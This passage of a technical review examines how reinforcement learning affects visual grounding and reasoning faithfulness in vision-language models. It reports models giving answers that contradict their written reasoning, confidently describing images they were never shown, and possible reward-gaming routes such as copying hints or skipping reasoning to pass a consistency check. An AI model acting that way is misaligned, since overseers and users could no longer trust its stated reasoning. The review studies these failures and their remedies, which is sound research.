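| Points lost with a grey image | 13.0 | 11.5 | 12.5 |
| Points lost with a swapped image | 12.7 | 10.5 | 10.0 |
| Answers that changed after the swap (%) | 48.2 | 50.0 | 39.8 |

Zafar and colleagues conclude that training on images and text raised accuracy but weakened visual grounding. Their main evidence is the last row, which needs careful interpretation because they assume a model ignored the image if its answer stayed the same when the image changed. If the question is whether a scan shows a fracture, a model can examine both scans and correctly answer "no" twice. A model with unstable answers will also change them more often, whether or not it understands the images, so training could lower the share of changed answers just by making answers more stable.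 Training hardly changed how much accuracy the model lost when given a grey image.

The results on the PMC-VQA benchmark are harder to dismiss. The third model, which had trained on questions from this dataset, scored 57% with correct images, against 50% for the model without medical training. It scored 48% against 29% with grey images, and 44% against 25% with swapped images. Accuracy therefore rose by 7 points with the right image and by 19 points without it, so the model had evidently learned patterns in the questions and answer options. Each figure is based on only 100 questions and has a margin of error of almost 10 points, but a 19-point rise with both grey and swapped images is unlikely to be chance.

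The evidence for the study's most striking result is weaker. On PathVQA, a set of questions about pathology images, the text-trained model scored 65% with swapped images and 56% with the correct ones. This difference may be noise, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 21 points in favour of the swapped images to 5 points in favour of the correct ones.

One example shows how this could mislead a doctor. The researchers asked whether a patient's liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal CT scan. The text-trained model wrote that a chest X-ray does not show the liver in detail, then described the liver as normal in size and shape. The model trained on images and text declined to reach a conclusion. In this case it used the image better, despite its lower score for changed answers.

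### High scores without any image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four commercial models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, benchmark questions without the images and did not mention that the images were missing. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. They often confidently described details of the missing images, including car number plates and medical findings.

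Part of that accuracy comes from lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so guessing gets half of them right. A model that scores 75% with images would keep two thirds of its accuracy by guessing alone. Dependence on the image also varies widely. In another run in the same paper, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 32% of the questions on a microscopy benchmark without images, compared with 68.8% with them.

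But guessing can't explain the paper's chest X-ray result. Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On held-out questions, it beat every commercial model they compared and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions and options must reveal many of the answers. A model trained with verifiable rewards could use the same clues to earn rewards.

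Researchers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse when told this than when the image was left out without comment, so the usual check misses some of these questions. Asadi and colleagues instead removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the image, which eliminated about three quarters of each of three benchmarks. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. This suggests that the filter also selects questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, and that the filtered score therefore understates the model's ability to use images.

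Asadi and colleagues tested finished products rather than comparing models before and after reinforcement learning, so they can't show whether the training made the problem worse. They also say they do not claim that models never use images. But their results show that a higher benchmark score is weak evidence of better vision.

The models may also have more than one way of answering without an image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) studied the internal activations of two open models and found patterns consistent with two ways of doing so. In the first, the model behaves as if it had been given an image. In the second, it answers from the language prior without using visual information. Cleaning up benchmark questions would probably help only with the second.

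### Does longer reasoning weaken perception?

Training with verifiable rewards often leads models to write out their reasoning before answering, and that text might itself make them rely less on the image. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. On five benchmarks that test perception and hallucination, the reasoning models did worse at both 3 and 7 billion parameters.

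To find out why, they examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token when it produces the next one. The reasoning model they studied gave less attention to visual tokens than its base model did, and more to the question's text. Longer traces reduced visual attention further.

Some of this decline is arithmetic. Attention weights add up to one, and the image shares that total with every token added to the trace. If a model spread its attention evenly over 1,024 visual tokens and 50 text tokens, the image would receive 95%. After another 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it would receive 49%, even though attention was still spread evenly. A falling share therefore doesn't prove that the model has stopped using the image.

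Liu and colleagues then varied the length of the reasoning in three ways. First, they capped the number of tokens. Second, they added "Wait" when the model stopped, so that it kept going. Third, they calculated the average difference between the model's internal activations on long and short traces, then added or subtracted a multiple of it to make the model write more or less.

Accuracy generally rose with the length of the reasoning trace and then fell. It peaked at longer traces for mathematical questions than for perception questions, and removing the reasoning altogether lowered accuracy on both. The third method may exaggerate this pattern, because a strong push in either direction moves the model away from its normal operation, which could itself lower accuracy. But Liu and colleagues report the same trend across the methods.

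They also released a score called RH-AUC and a benchmark called RH-Bench, which has 500 reasoning questions and 500 perception questions. To calculate the score, they test a model at several reasoning lengths, rescale its accuracies to run from 0 to 1, plot perception accuracy against reasoning accuracy and measure the area under the curve. A higher score is meant to indicate a better balance between the two. The table shows their results for the 7B models, with accuracy in per cent.

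| Model | Training | Perception | Reasoning | RH-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-OneVision | Warm start, then RL | 55.7 | 44.2 | 0.46 |
| OpenVLThinker | Warm start, then RL | 59.2 | 48.9 | 0.54 |
| ThinkLite-VL | RL only | 63.3 | 50.4 | 0.52 |
| MM-Eureka | RL only | 62.0 | 54.0 | 0.55 |
| MM-R1 | RL only | 60.3 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| Ocean-R1 | RL only | 62.3 | 51.8 | 0.63 |

The four models trained only with reinforcement learning (RL) had higher perception accuracy than the two that had a warm start, and they wrote shorter traces on perception questions. Liu and colleagues argue that a warm start teaches models to imitate rigid reasoning paths. But the models also differ in their training data, and only two had a warm start. Among the 3B models, the one with a warm start fell between the two without one.

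RH-AUC is hard to interpret. The 3B version of Ocean-R1 scores 0.53, slightly above ThinkLite-VL-7B, although it is about 10 points less accurate on perception and 5 on reasoning. The score evidently reflects the shape of the trade-off more than how good a model is, so the plain accuracies are more informative.

### Do models forget the image?

In *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) stopped R1-OneVision, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker partway through their normal reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. Early reasoning improved accuracy, but later reasoning helped little and sometimes reduced it. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two benchmarks that depend heavily on visual detail, accuracy ended more than 2 points below its peak.

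They then had GPT-5 classify Vision-R1's errors. About 55% were perception mistakes and 33% were logic mistakes. In many of the perception cases, the model would have given the right answer if it had stopped earlier. But this count includes any case where at least one of many stopping points gave the right answer, which will sometimes happen by luck on multiple-choice questions. With a single fixed stopping point, between 4.5% and 8.8% of errors were recoverable. Stopping early can also spoil answers that would have been right, so the 2-point fall in accuracy is a better measure of the net harm.

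Tian and colleagues attribute this harm to "visual forgetting". In one example they plotted, attention to the image fell almost to nothing as the trace went on. They tried two remedies that need no training. One shows the model the image again at four points in the trace, and the other inserts sentences such as "I have to look back". Both immediately raised attention to the image. Showing the image again worked better, improving average accuracy by about 1.5 points over normal reasoning.

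Their training method, VAPO (vision-anchored policy optimisation), checks whether the model can still answer simple questions about the image while it reasons. GPT-5 first writes 20 short claims about each training image, half true and half false, without seeing the question. During training, the method cuts each rollout at 20 random points. At each cut it adds one claim and has the model judge it true or false. The perception reward is a weighted share of correct judgements:

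$$R_{\mathrm{perc}}=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k},\qquad w_k=\exp\!\left(\beta\,\frac{a_k}{T}\right).$$

Here $s_k$ is 1 if the model judges claim $k$ correctly and 0 if not, $a_k$ is the position of the cut and $T$ is the length of the rollout. With $\beta = 1.5$, a claim at the very end counts about 4.5 times as much as one at the start. The full reward is

$$R = R_{\mathrm{answer}} + R_{\mathrm{format}} + 0.1\,R_{\mathrm{perc}},$$

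where the last term applies only if the final answer is right. Without this condition, a model could collect the perception reward by writing very short traces and neglecting the question.

The perception term also provides a training signal when every answer in a GRPO group is correct, because the perception rewards can still differ.

VAPO raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score over ten benchmarks from 46.3% to 55.9%, compared with 51.5% for GRPO on the same data. Before training, the model judged the claims less accurately as the trace went on, until it was close to random guessing. After training, about 90% of its judgements were correct throughout the trace. Using the claims as extra training questions gave much less benefit, so the gain did not come simply from more data.

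VAPO doesn't check what the trace says about the image, though. It rewards a trace if the model can still judge general claims about the image after writing it. In the three-cups example, a model could write "one on the shelf", then correctly reject a separate claim that the image contains a shelf, and receive full reward despite the contradiction. The results show that the model kept better access to the image while reasoning, but they don't show that its written steps became more accurate.

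### Attention, warm starts or training data?

Rewarding attention to the image barely improved accuracy, so falling attention is not the whole problem. When Tian and colleagues replaced the perception reward with one for the share of attention that goes to the image, average accuracy on six benchmarks was 51.8%, compared with 51.6% for GRPO and 56.0% for VAPO. What the model does with the visual information matters more than how much total attention the image receives.

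Length may not be the main cause either. Tian and colleagues split their test questions by whether the trained model's trace was shorter or longer than 300 tokens. Raising the number of claims per rollout from 1 to 20 improved accuracy by 4.8 points on questions with short traces and 4.5 points on those with long ones. If VAPO mainly prevented gradual forgetting, it should have helped more with the long traces, so it may instead improve perception generally.

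Other attention studies also complicate the idea that models drift steadily away from the image. *Deeper Thought, Weaker Aim* (2026) found that prompts such as "think step by step" scatter attention away from the regions relevant to the question. A model could then attend to the image as much as before and still miss the important part. *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that smaller models attend to the image on and off while reasoning, then sharply when they answer. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that cutting short the processing of image tokens inside the network hurt accuracy more when a model wrote out its reasoning than when it answered in one token, so written reasoning evidently keeps drawing on the image.

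The warm start is a plausible cause for some models. Vision-R1, for example, learned from traces that DeepSeek-R1 generated from a description of the image, not the image itself. But the scores Tian and colleagues list don't follow the pattern Liu and colleagues found. Compared with the base model, Vision-R1 gained 6.5 points on MMStar and lost 0.5 on HallusionBench. VLAA-Thinker, which had no warm start, lost 5.2 points on MMStar and gained 4.7 on HallusionBench.

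Training data probably matters too. MM-R1 was trained on 6,000 mathematics examples but has a better RH-AUC than R1-OneVision, which was trained on about 157,000 examples of mixed types. Liu and colleagues point out that they compared existing models without retraining any, so they can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

Reinforcement learning may not always harm perception. In a controlled comparison, Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with ordinary GRPO on 39,000 varied examples, without a warm start. Its score rose from 54.9% to 58.9% on MMStar and from 50.0% to 53.2% on HallusionBench. The losses that Liu and colleagues found may therefore be due more to how particular models were trained, or to the particular benchmarks, than to answer rewards themselves.

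### Do newer models have the same problem?

The main results from Liu and colleagues and from Tian and colleagues come from models built on Qwen2.5-VL, which was released in early 2025. These models produced short reasoning traces, averaging under 300 tokens in the tests by Tian and colleagues. The evidence on newer models is mixed.

Tian and colleagues also trained Qwen3-VL-8B. Ordinary GRPO raised its accuracy by about 5 points on each of two geometry-heavy benchmarks, but by only 1.0 on MMStar and 1.2 on HallusionBench. Perception improved, but much less than mathematics. VAPO again beat GRPO, with an average of 68.8% against 64.9%.

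There is less evidence that long reasoning leads newer models to abandon a correct answer. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tracked models' confidence in each possible answer as they reasoned. When they answered correctly, the ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B settled on its answer after 1.3 steps on average, and the reasoning version after 4.8. Once a model had settled, further reasoning rarely changed its answer.

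That stability is a problem when the early steps are wrong. In *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) let a model reason about one image, then replaced it with a similar image that had a different correct answer. They added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again" to the reasoning trace and had the model continue. The largest Qwen3-VL reasoning model scored 88.8% when it saw the second image from the start, but only 34.1% after the swap. The reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points, compared with 17.9 for the ordinary version.

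The models could process the new image. When the instruction to look again came in a new user message, the largest model's accuracy recovered to 85.4%. Tian and colleagues inserted the repeated image as a user message in the first remedy they tried, so some of its benefit may have come from the message rather than the image.

Images don't normally change while a model is reasoning, so the swap exaggerates the conflict between trace and image. But when a model misreads a scan in its first step, a similar conflict lasts for the rest of the trace. A later line such as "checking the image again" therefore gives the radiologist little reassurance that the model has done so.

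## Do the written steps still lead to the answer after training?

In the image-swap experiment, models held on to what they had already written even when the picture changed, but a model's answer doesn't always follow its trace. Models trained with verifiable rewards often write a trace that argues for one option and then choose another. Zhao and colleagues at Apple studied this kind of inconsistency in five existing models and then in their own training runs.

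### Planting false hints

The five models are SpaceR, Video-R1, Vision-R1, VLAA-Thinker and ViGoRL-Spatial. Their developers all started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and used reinforcement learning. The test questions are mostly easy for people, such as how many chairs a picture shows or whether a lamp is above a table. Zhao and colleagues asked the questions normally and then made one change at a time:

- **Misleading caption.** A false sentence comes before the question, such as "This is an image with five chairs."
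- **Wrong opening thought.** The same false claim appears as the start of the model's own trace, and the model continues from there.
- **No room to think.** The trace contains only a filler sentence, so the model must answer immediately.

Taking away the reasoning made little difference on most of these questions. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | SpaceR | Video-R1 | Vision-R1 | VLAA-Thinker | ViGoRL-Spatial |
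|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3DSRBench | −1.4 | +0.3 | −0.6 | −1.2 | +1.3 |
| CV-Bench | −1.3 | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| Spatial-MM, one or two objects | −0.1 | −0.5 | −2.3 | −0.3 | +1.0 |
| Spatial-MM, several steps | +6.2 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +1.3 | +5.2 |
| WhatsUp | −0.1 | −0.7 | +0.2 | +0.6 | +2.3 |

ViGoRL-Spatial did better without its reasoning on all five benchmarks. The fourth row is the most surprising, because reasoning ought to help with questions that need several steps. All five models scored below the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B (61.2%) on these questions when they reasoned normally, and SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial returned to about its level when prevented from reasoning. That benchmark has only about 310 questions, so a gain of five points is about 16 answers. On some harder tests of real-world images, removing the reasoning lowered scores. VLAA-Thinker lost 6.4 points on one and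 Video-R1 lost 5.8 on another.

False hints, given as a misleading caption or a wrong opening thought, did much more damage and lowered accuracy substantially. The extra text alone did not cause the drop, since the uninformative caption "This is an image" barely changed accuracy and a correct hint raised it. Adding a disclaimer such as "but I could be wrong" recovered some of the lost accuracy but also reduced the benefit of a correct hint. This suggests that the models were reacting to the wording rather than checking the hint against the image.

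Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the models were merely unsure and had no way to indicate it. They added an "I'm not sure" option, but no model chose it for more than about 12% of questions on average, and accuracy usually fell.

The damage is easiest to compare on a different task, in which the model draws a box around the object described in a phrase. The hint gave the wrong side of the image as the object's location. The table shows how much the average overlap with the correct box (IoU) fell relative to each model's normal score.

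| Model | Misleading caption | Wrong opening thought |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −6% | – |
| VLAA-Thinker | −6% | −22% |
| Vision-R1 | −13% | −11% |
| SpaceR | −39% | −80% |
| Video-R1 | −52% | −19% |

SpaceR and Video-R1 were far easier to mislead with a caption than the model they were built from, while VLAA-Thinker was no easier to mislead. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make a model rely more on text.

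### Right answers after wrong reasoning

Some models kept much of their accuracy despite a wrong opening thought, so Zhao and colleagues checked whether their traces supported their answers. A text-only judge model, Qwen3-32B, compared the last conclusion in each trace with the answer given. Many of the correct answers contradicted the trace. In one example, SpaceR's trace began with the false claim that some yellow apples were at the top of the picture. The model continued from that claim and concluded that the apples were at the top, but then gave the correct answer, "bottom right".

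Human annotators also read 600 responses from SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial, a third of them to normal questions and the rest to questions with a wrong opening thought. They judged 29% inconsistent. Misleading captions caused less inconsistency, although 10–15% of responses still gave a correct answer that the trace did not support. Models usually ignored the caption and described the scene themselves when they answered correctly, but mostly followed it in both the trace and the answer when they answered wrongly.

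The models that best resisted a wrong opening thought were also the least consistent. Much of this follows from the design of the test. Suppose two models each continue 100 traces that begin with a false claim, and each corrects the claim in 20 traces and keeps it in 80. The first model always answers as its trace concludes, so it gets 20 questions right and is perfectly consistent. The second goes back to the image when it answers and reads it correctly in 60 of the 80 uncorrected cases. It gets 80 questions right, but 60 of those answers contradict its traces.

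To be both accurate and consistent, a model has to correct the error within the trace. Models occasionally did this. Vision-R1 first placed a boat far from some potted plants, then wrote "wait", described the scene again and concluded that the boat was next to them. Other corrections relied on general knowledge, such as the fact that kites usually fly high, and may not have used the image.

The test's design can't fully explain the inconsistency, because the same models were also the least consistent on normal questions. An answer that departs from the trace also doesn't always mean that the model saw the image correctly. When Zhao and colleagues planted a correct opening thought, accuracy rose, but the remaining wrong answers often contradicted traces that supported the right answer.

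The probabilities the models gave to each answer letter show a similar split. With a wrong opening thought, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 gave the correct letter a probability close to zero, while SpaceR and ViGoRL-Spatial kept it fairly high. Zhao and colleagues then measured how well the probability of the correct letter on the normal question predicts which answers survive a wrong opening thought. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. SpaceR scored 0.95, Video-R1 0.88 and ViGoRL-Spatial 0.81, compared with 0.64 for Vision-R1 and 0.61 for VLAA-Thinker. Zhao and colleagues call models like SpaceR "stubborn experts", which keep to what they saw and disregard the trace.

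This test requires knowing the correct answer, so a user couldn't apply it. Entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the options, needs no answer key, but it predicted less well for four of the five models, with scores between 0.61 and 0.81. Resistance to wrong opening thoughts also depends on the task. SpaceR resisted them on multiple-choice questions but lost 80% of its overlap when drawing boxes. Only 45% of its boxes moved in the suggested direction, so the planted text may have disrupted the model generally as well as misleading it.

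### Following consistency through training

These comparisons can't show what caused the inconsistency, because the five models differ in their data and training methods. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B themselves with GRPO and tested checkpoints saved during training. A response received a reward of 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0.1 for the format alone and 0 otherwise. They used no KL penalty.

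They compared three sets of training data. The first had 32,000 spatial questions and 15,000 counting questions, and the second added 2,100 geometry problems. The third was the same as the second, except that 40% of the spatial and counting questions included hints. The hints were split equally among correct captions, false captions, correct opening thoughts and wrong opening thoughts. If all the hints had been false, the model could have learned to reject them all.

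Accuracy rose during training, both on normal questions and on those with misleading text. Adding geometry improved accuracy on most of the benchmarks, although none is a geometry test. Training with hints brought accuracy under misleading captions close to its normal level. It helped less against wrong opening thoughts, perhaps because a model strongly tends to continue a trace once it has begun.

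Answer consistency generally fell in all three runs, even on normal questions. The hints slowed this decline on questions with misleading captions but did not stop it. Entropy also fell throughout training, so the models became more certain of their answers while their traces became less consistent with those answers.

### Why the trace can drift

In the three-cups example, the reasoning in trace B ends with two cups but the final answer is 3, so GRPO reinforces the false conclusion along with the correct answer. This explains why training fails to penalise inconsistency, but not why inconsistency increases.

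A likely explanation is that the model can base its answer directly on the visual tokens as well as on the trace. Suppose the trace's conclusion is right 60% of the time and the model's direct reading of the image is right 70% of the time. When they disagree and one of them is right, the direct reading is right more often. Training then rewards the model for answering from the image instead of the trace, without requiring the trace to become more accurate.

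*GRPO-CARE* (2025), an earlier study of the problem, gives some evidence for this explanation. After GRPO, its model gave more attention to important objects, such as a ball on a golf tee, even when the trace never mentioned them. In one case the trace suggested moving the ball to the tee, but the model answered "hit ball with club". The small effect of removing the trace in the Apple tests also fits this explanation. None of these results establishes what computation produced a particular answer, which is a question of causal faithfulness.

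### Rewarding consistency directly

One remedy for a reward that ignores the trace is to include the trace in it. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3 check each response during training and gave credit for a correct answer only if the trace agreed with it, so trace B would earn no credit for its answer. This kept answers and traces aligned, and on normal questions it generally increased the share of responses that were both correct and consistent. But the models also relied more on misleading text, since tying the answer to the trace removes the chance to recover when the trace is wrong.

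Combining the consistency reward with the hints made training unstable, and the model often learned to copy the hints. One question, about what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates, came with a caption that wrongly identified the item as celery sticks. The model trained with hints alone wrote its own description of the scene and correctly answered "carrot sticks", but the model trained with both hints and the consistency reward repeated the caption and answered "celery sticks".

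Zhao and colleagues suggest that correct hints offered an easy way to earn the full reward, since copying one produces a correct trace and answer that agree. But half of the hints were false, and copying a false one earns nothing. Copying every hint should therefore earn less on average than looking at the image if the model can answer more than half of these questions correctly and consistently by itself.

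The way GRPO forms its groups may explain why the model still learned to copy the hint. When the hinted opening thought is wrong, the model's correct answers often contradict its trace, so the new reward gives them no more credit than wrong answers. If no rollout in a group receives credit for its answer, the group provides no training signal for resisting the hint. Groups with correct hints still contain successes, many of which come from copying. This is an inference from how the reward works, and the published runs do not test it.

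The consistency check may also have let a model pass by writing no reasoning. The judge's instructions for the main tests count a response with no reasoning trace as consistent, and the reward may have used the same rule. In another published example, the model trained with both changes skipped its reasoning and answered "right" to a yes-or-no question about whether one person stood to the right of another.

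### Commercial models were more consistent

Zhao and colleagues ran the same tests on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. False hints did less harm to these models, and their answers agreed with their traces much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and the hardest to mislead.

The results for the commercial models aren't quite comparable with those for the open models. Outsiders can't write the beginning of a commercial model's trace, so the researchers put the wrong thought in the prompt and told the model to start from it. They also excluded responses that contained no answer. Commercial models can also reason privately before they write a visible response, so the trace that the judge saw may be an after-the-fact explanation, which would tend to agree with the answer.

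Zhao and colleagues conclude that the gap reflects a shortcoming in current reinforcement learning methods, not a limit set by the task. The results support ruling out the task, since some models can be both accurate and consistent on these questions. But they can't show that the training method is responsible, because the commercial models also differ from the open ones in pretraining, data and probably size. Their developers haven't published enough detail to separate these causes.

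The commercial models' mistakes also show that the caption test is ambiguous. Given a picture of four bananas and the sentence "This is an image with zero bananas", Gemini 2.5 Pro counted four in its trace, but then treated the user's sentence as a premise to accept and answered zero. Given a picture of one cat and its reflection, however, it rejected a caption that mentioned two cats. The banana answer is wrong about the image, but it follows consistently from a questionable reading of the prompt. A radiologist whose referral note named the wrong side of the body would want the model to point out the conflict rather than accept the note.

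### Could the measurements be misleading?

The consistency scores come from judge models, which agree well with one another. Zhao and colleagues repeated the check with two other models and found a Fleiss' kappa of 0.81 to 0.88 across the five benchmarks (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement). In the study of 600 responses, Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of the human annotators 91.8% of the time. In most disagreements, it called a response inconsistent when people did not, so it rated 35% of responses inconsistent, compared with 29% for people. An error of that size is too small to explain the frequent inconsistency, and a constant error would not make consistency scores decline during training.

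A greater concern is that, in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, changing the random seed sometimes affected the results more than changing the data did. Conclusions about which data mixture is best, including the benefit of adding geometry, are therefore tentative. The finding that consistency generally fell is more secure because it held for all three mixtures.

Most of the questions are multiple choice, which also affects the numbers. If a question has only two options and the trace supports the wrong one, any answer that contradicts the trace must be correct. With four options, an answer picked at random from the other three is correct a third of the time. Some correct answers that contradict their traces may therefore be correct by chance, without the model having used any information that the trace missed.

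On MMBench, a more general test, the same models' reasoning traces were noticeably more consistent with their answers than on the spatial benchmarks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that many MMBench questions can be answered from prior knowledge or cues in the text, so the trace and the answer agree without much use of the image. If so, high consistency is not evidence of good visual grounding.

### The same pattern in other studies

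Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, found a similar decline on mathematics and general knowledge questions. They also trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with GRPO, but on different data and with a KL penalty, so the lack of a penalty in the Apple runs can't be the whole cause. The share of inconsistent responses rose from 6% at step 60 to 19% at step 140. The table shows average percentages over five benchmarks, with 500 questions from each.

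| Training | Correct | Correct and consistent | Correct but inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 47.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward for answers only | 53.6 | 47.4 | 6.2 |
| Plus a separate score for each trace | 53.8 | 52.3 | 1.5 |
| Plus a ranking of correct responses | 55.9 | 54.7 | 1.2 |

When training rewarded only the answer, accuracy rose by 4.6 points, but nearly all of that gain came from answers that the written steps did not support. The share of responses that were both correct and consistent peaked at 51.2% after 20 to 30 training steps and then fell, so stopping early would have kept some of the real improvement. A smaller 3-billion-parameter model started with a larger share of correct but inconsistent answers, and that share also rose.

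At the end of training, only about a third of the inconsistent responses had a correct answer, compared with more than half of all responses. The model often departed from its trace and was still wrong, and it may sometimes have abandoned a correct conclusion. These figures complicate the idea that the model gives inconsistent answers because it reads the image well and ignores a bad trace.

Kancheti and colleagues also saw inconsistency rise, from 7.4% to 26.1%, in ordinary GRPO training on spatial reasoning. *CORA* (2026) describes contradictions between trace and answer as widespread during GRPO and also attributes them to a reward that covers only the answer. There is less evidence from model families other than Qwen2.5-VL, which Zhao and colleagues and Jia and colleagues used for all their training runs. Zhao and colleagues found that false hints also lowered accuracy and consistency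 in InternVL3-8B and a spatial reasoning model built on it, but they did not follow those models through training.

The last row of the table shows that a model can gain accuracy without losing consistency. To train that version, a judge model compares all the correct responses to a question and ranks them by the quality of their reasoning. If it ranks one response first, two tied in the middle and one last, their rewards become 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5, while wrong answers still earn 0. The average reward for a correct answer stays at 1, so the ranking only shifts reward from responses with weaker reasoning to those with stronger reasoning.

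However, the judge that ranks the responses receives only text, so trace A in the three-cups example could still rank first despite its imaginary shelf.

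## Can rewards for individual steps repair the reasoning?

A judge can catch the imaginary shelf in trace A only if it sees the image. Kancheti and colleagues put such a judge into training. Their method, Faithful GRPO, combines the usual reward for the answer with step rewards, which depend on the content of individual steps. (Many papers call these process rewards.)

They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 45,000 reasoning traces from the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B. The traces include coordinates of boxes around the objects mentioned, and some include a mistake and its correction. They then used reinforcement learning on about 49,000 questions, many of them about how objects are arranged.

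Over 1,000 training steps of ordinary GRPO, inconsistency rose from 7.4% to 26.1%, while average accuracy on seven spatial benchmarks rose from 57.7% to 65.1%. More than a quarter of the visual claims in the final traces were false. In one response, the model counted two giraffes in its trace but answered three, which was correct.

### Rewards for consistency, sentences and boxes

The consistency reward is 1 if a text-only judge finds that the trace leads to the answer and 0 otherwise, so trace A passes and trace B fails.

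The grounding reward is the share of visual sentences that are correct. A filter removes sentences such as "Let me look more closely", and a vision-language model judges each remaining sentence using the image, the question and the trace so far. Trace A is a single sentence that contains false claims, so it would score 0.

When the training data include true boxes, the box reward compares them with the boxes in the trace. It pairs each predicted box with a true box and scores their overlap, deducting for misplaced centres and wrong proportions. It then divides the total by the number of predicted or true boxes, whichever is larger, so a trace with three perfect boxes and three unnecessary ones scores 0.5.

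The consistency and grounding rewards count only when the final answer is right. Otherwise a model could earn them by describing the easy parts of an image accurately, drawing a wrong conclusion and giving an answer that matches it.

### Multipliers that grow when a threshold is missed

Kancheti and colleagues do not choose fixed weights for these rewards. They set a minimum for each one and maximise the ordinary reward for answer and format, $R_{\text{task}}$, subject to those minimums:

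$$\max\ \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{task}}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[R_C]\ge 0.95,\quad \mathbb{E}[R_S]\ge 0.95,\quad \mathbb{E}[R_G]\ge 0.7.$$

Here $R_C$ is the consistency reward, $R_S$ the sentence reward and $R_G$ the box reward. Each has a multiplier, $\lambda_k$, that sets its weight in training. After each batch, the method compares the average score $\bar c_k$ with the threshold $\tau_k$ and adjusts the multiplier:

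$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k + \eta\,(\tau_k-\bar c_k),$$

keeping it between 0 and 5. The rate $\eta$ is 0.05 and the multipliers start at 1. If the consistency threshold is 0.95 and a batch scores 0.75, the multiplier rises by $0.05 \times 0.20 = 0.01$, from 1.00 to 1.01. At that rate it would take 100 batches to double. Because no score can exceed 1, a multiplier with a threshold of 0.95 can fall by at most 0.0025 per batch, so the pressure builds faster than it fades.

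The method then computes a separate group-relative advantage for each reward and adds them up:

$$A = A_{\text{task}}+\lambda_C A_C+\lambda_S A_S+\lambda_G A_G.$$

Suppose all five rollouts correctly answer "three" but only one, like trace B, contradicts itself. Every task advantage is then zero. The consistency rewards are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, which give four advantages of +0.5 and one of −2. With a multiplier of 1.01, the consistency term for the contradictory trace is −2.02, so training makes that trace less likely.

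If every rollout in a group gets the same score for a reward, normalising that reward separately still produces zero advantages. Separate normalisation therefore can't help for the reason Kancheti and colleagues give, which is that it keeps such a reward from cancelling out. It does rescale the differences between scores. If four traces have grounding scores of 1 and the fifth has 0.9, the fifth gets a grounding advantage of −2, the same as it would with a score of 0. Small differences in grounding therefore count as much as large ones, even when they come from a single mistake by the judge.

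The rewards also reach individual steps only indirectly. The judge marks each sentence, but the method averages the marks into one advantage for the whole rollout, so only comparisons across many rollouts can show the model which sentences lowered the reward.

### What Faithful GRPO changed

The share of correct visual sentences rose from 72.7% with ordinary GRPO to 86.0% with Faithful GRPO. The table compares the full method with simpler ways of using the same rewards.

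| Training | Accuracy (%) | Inconsistent responses (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 65.2 | 26.1 |
| Consistency and box rewards added | 65.0 | 4.2 |
| Consistency and box rewards multiplied in | 63.5 | 19.6 |
| Separate normalisation, consistency only | 66.2 | 0.5 |
| Separate normalisation, all rewards, fixed multipliers | 66.3 | 1.1 |
| Faithful GRPO | 67.2 | 1.7 |

Simply adding the rewards removed most of the inconsistency with almost no loss of accuracy. Normalising them separately did better on both consistency and accuracy, and letting the multipliers change added another 0.8 points of accuracy. The versions that add or multiply the rewards lack the sentence reward, so the comparison with the full method isn't quite fair to them.

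The reason multiplying did so badly is less clear. In that version, a right answer earns credit only if the trace agrees with it. Zhao and colleagues' consistency reward had the same condition and kept traces consistent with answers, so the condition alone can't explain the failure.

Faithful GRPO produces more responses that are both correct and consistent than ordinary GRPO does. For ordinary GRPO, the share is at most 65.2%, even if every inconsistent response had a wrong answer. For Faithful GRPO, it is at least 65.4%, even if every inconsistent response had a right answer. The true gap is probably much larger, because many of ordinary GRPO's correct answers contradict their traces.

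The gain in accuracy is small and uneven. More than half of it comes from MindCube, a benchmark that requires combining several views of a scene, where accuracy rose from 41.7% to 49.3%. Accuracy fell slightly on two of the other six benchmarks. For the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy rose from 61.3% to 62.4%. The results also don't include the spread across random seeds, which mattered a lot in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

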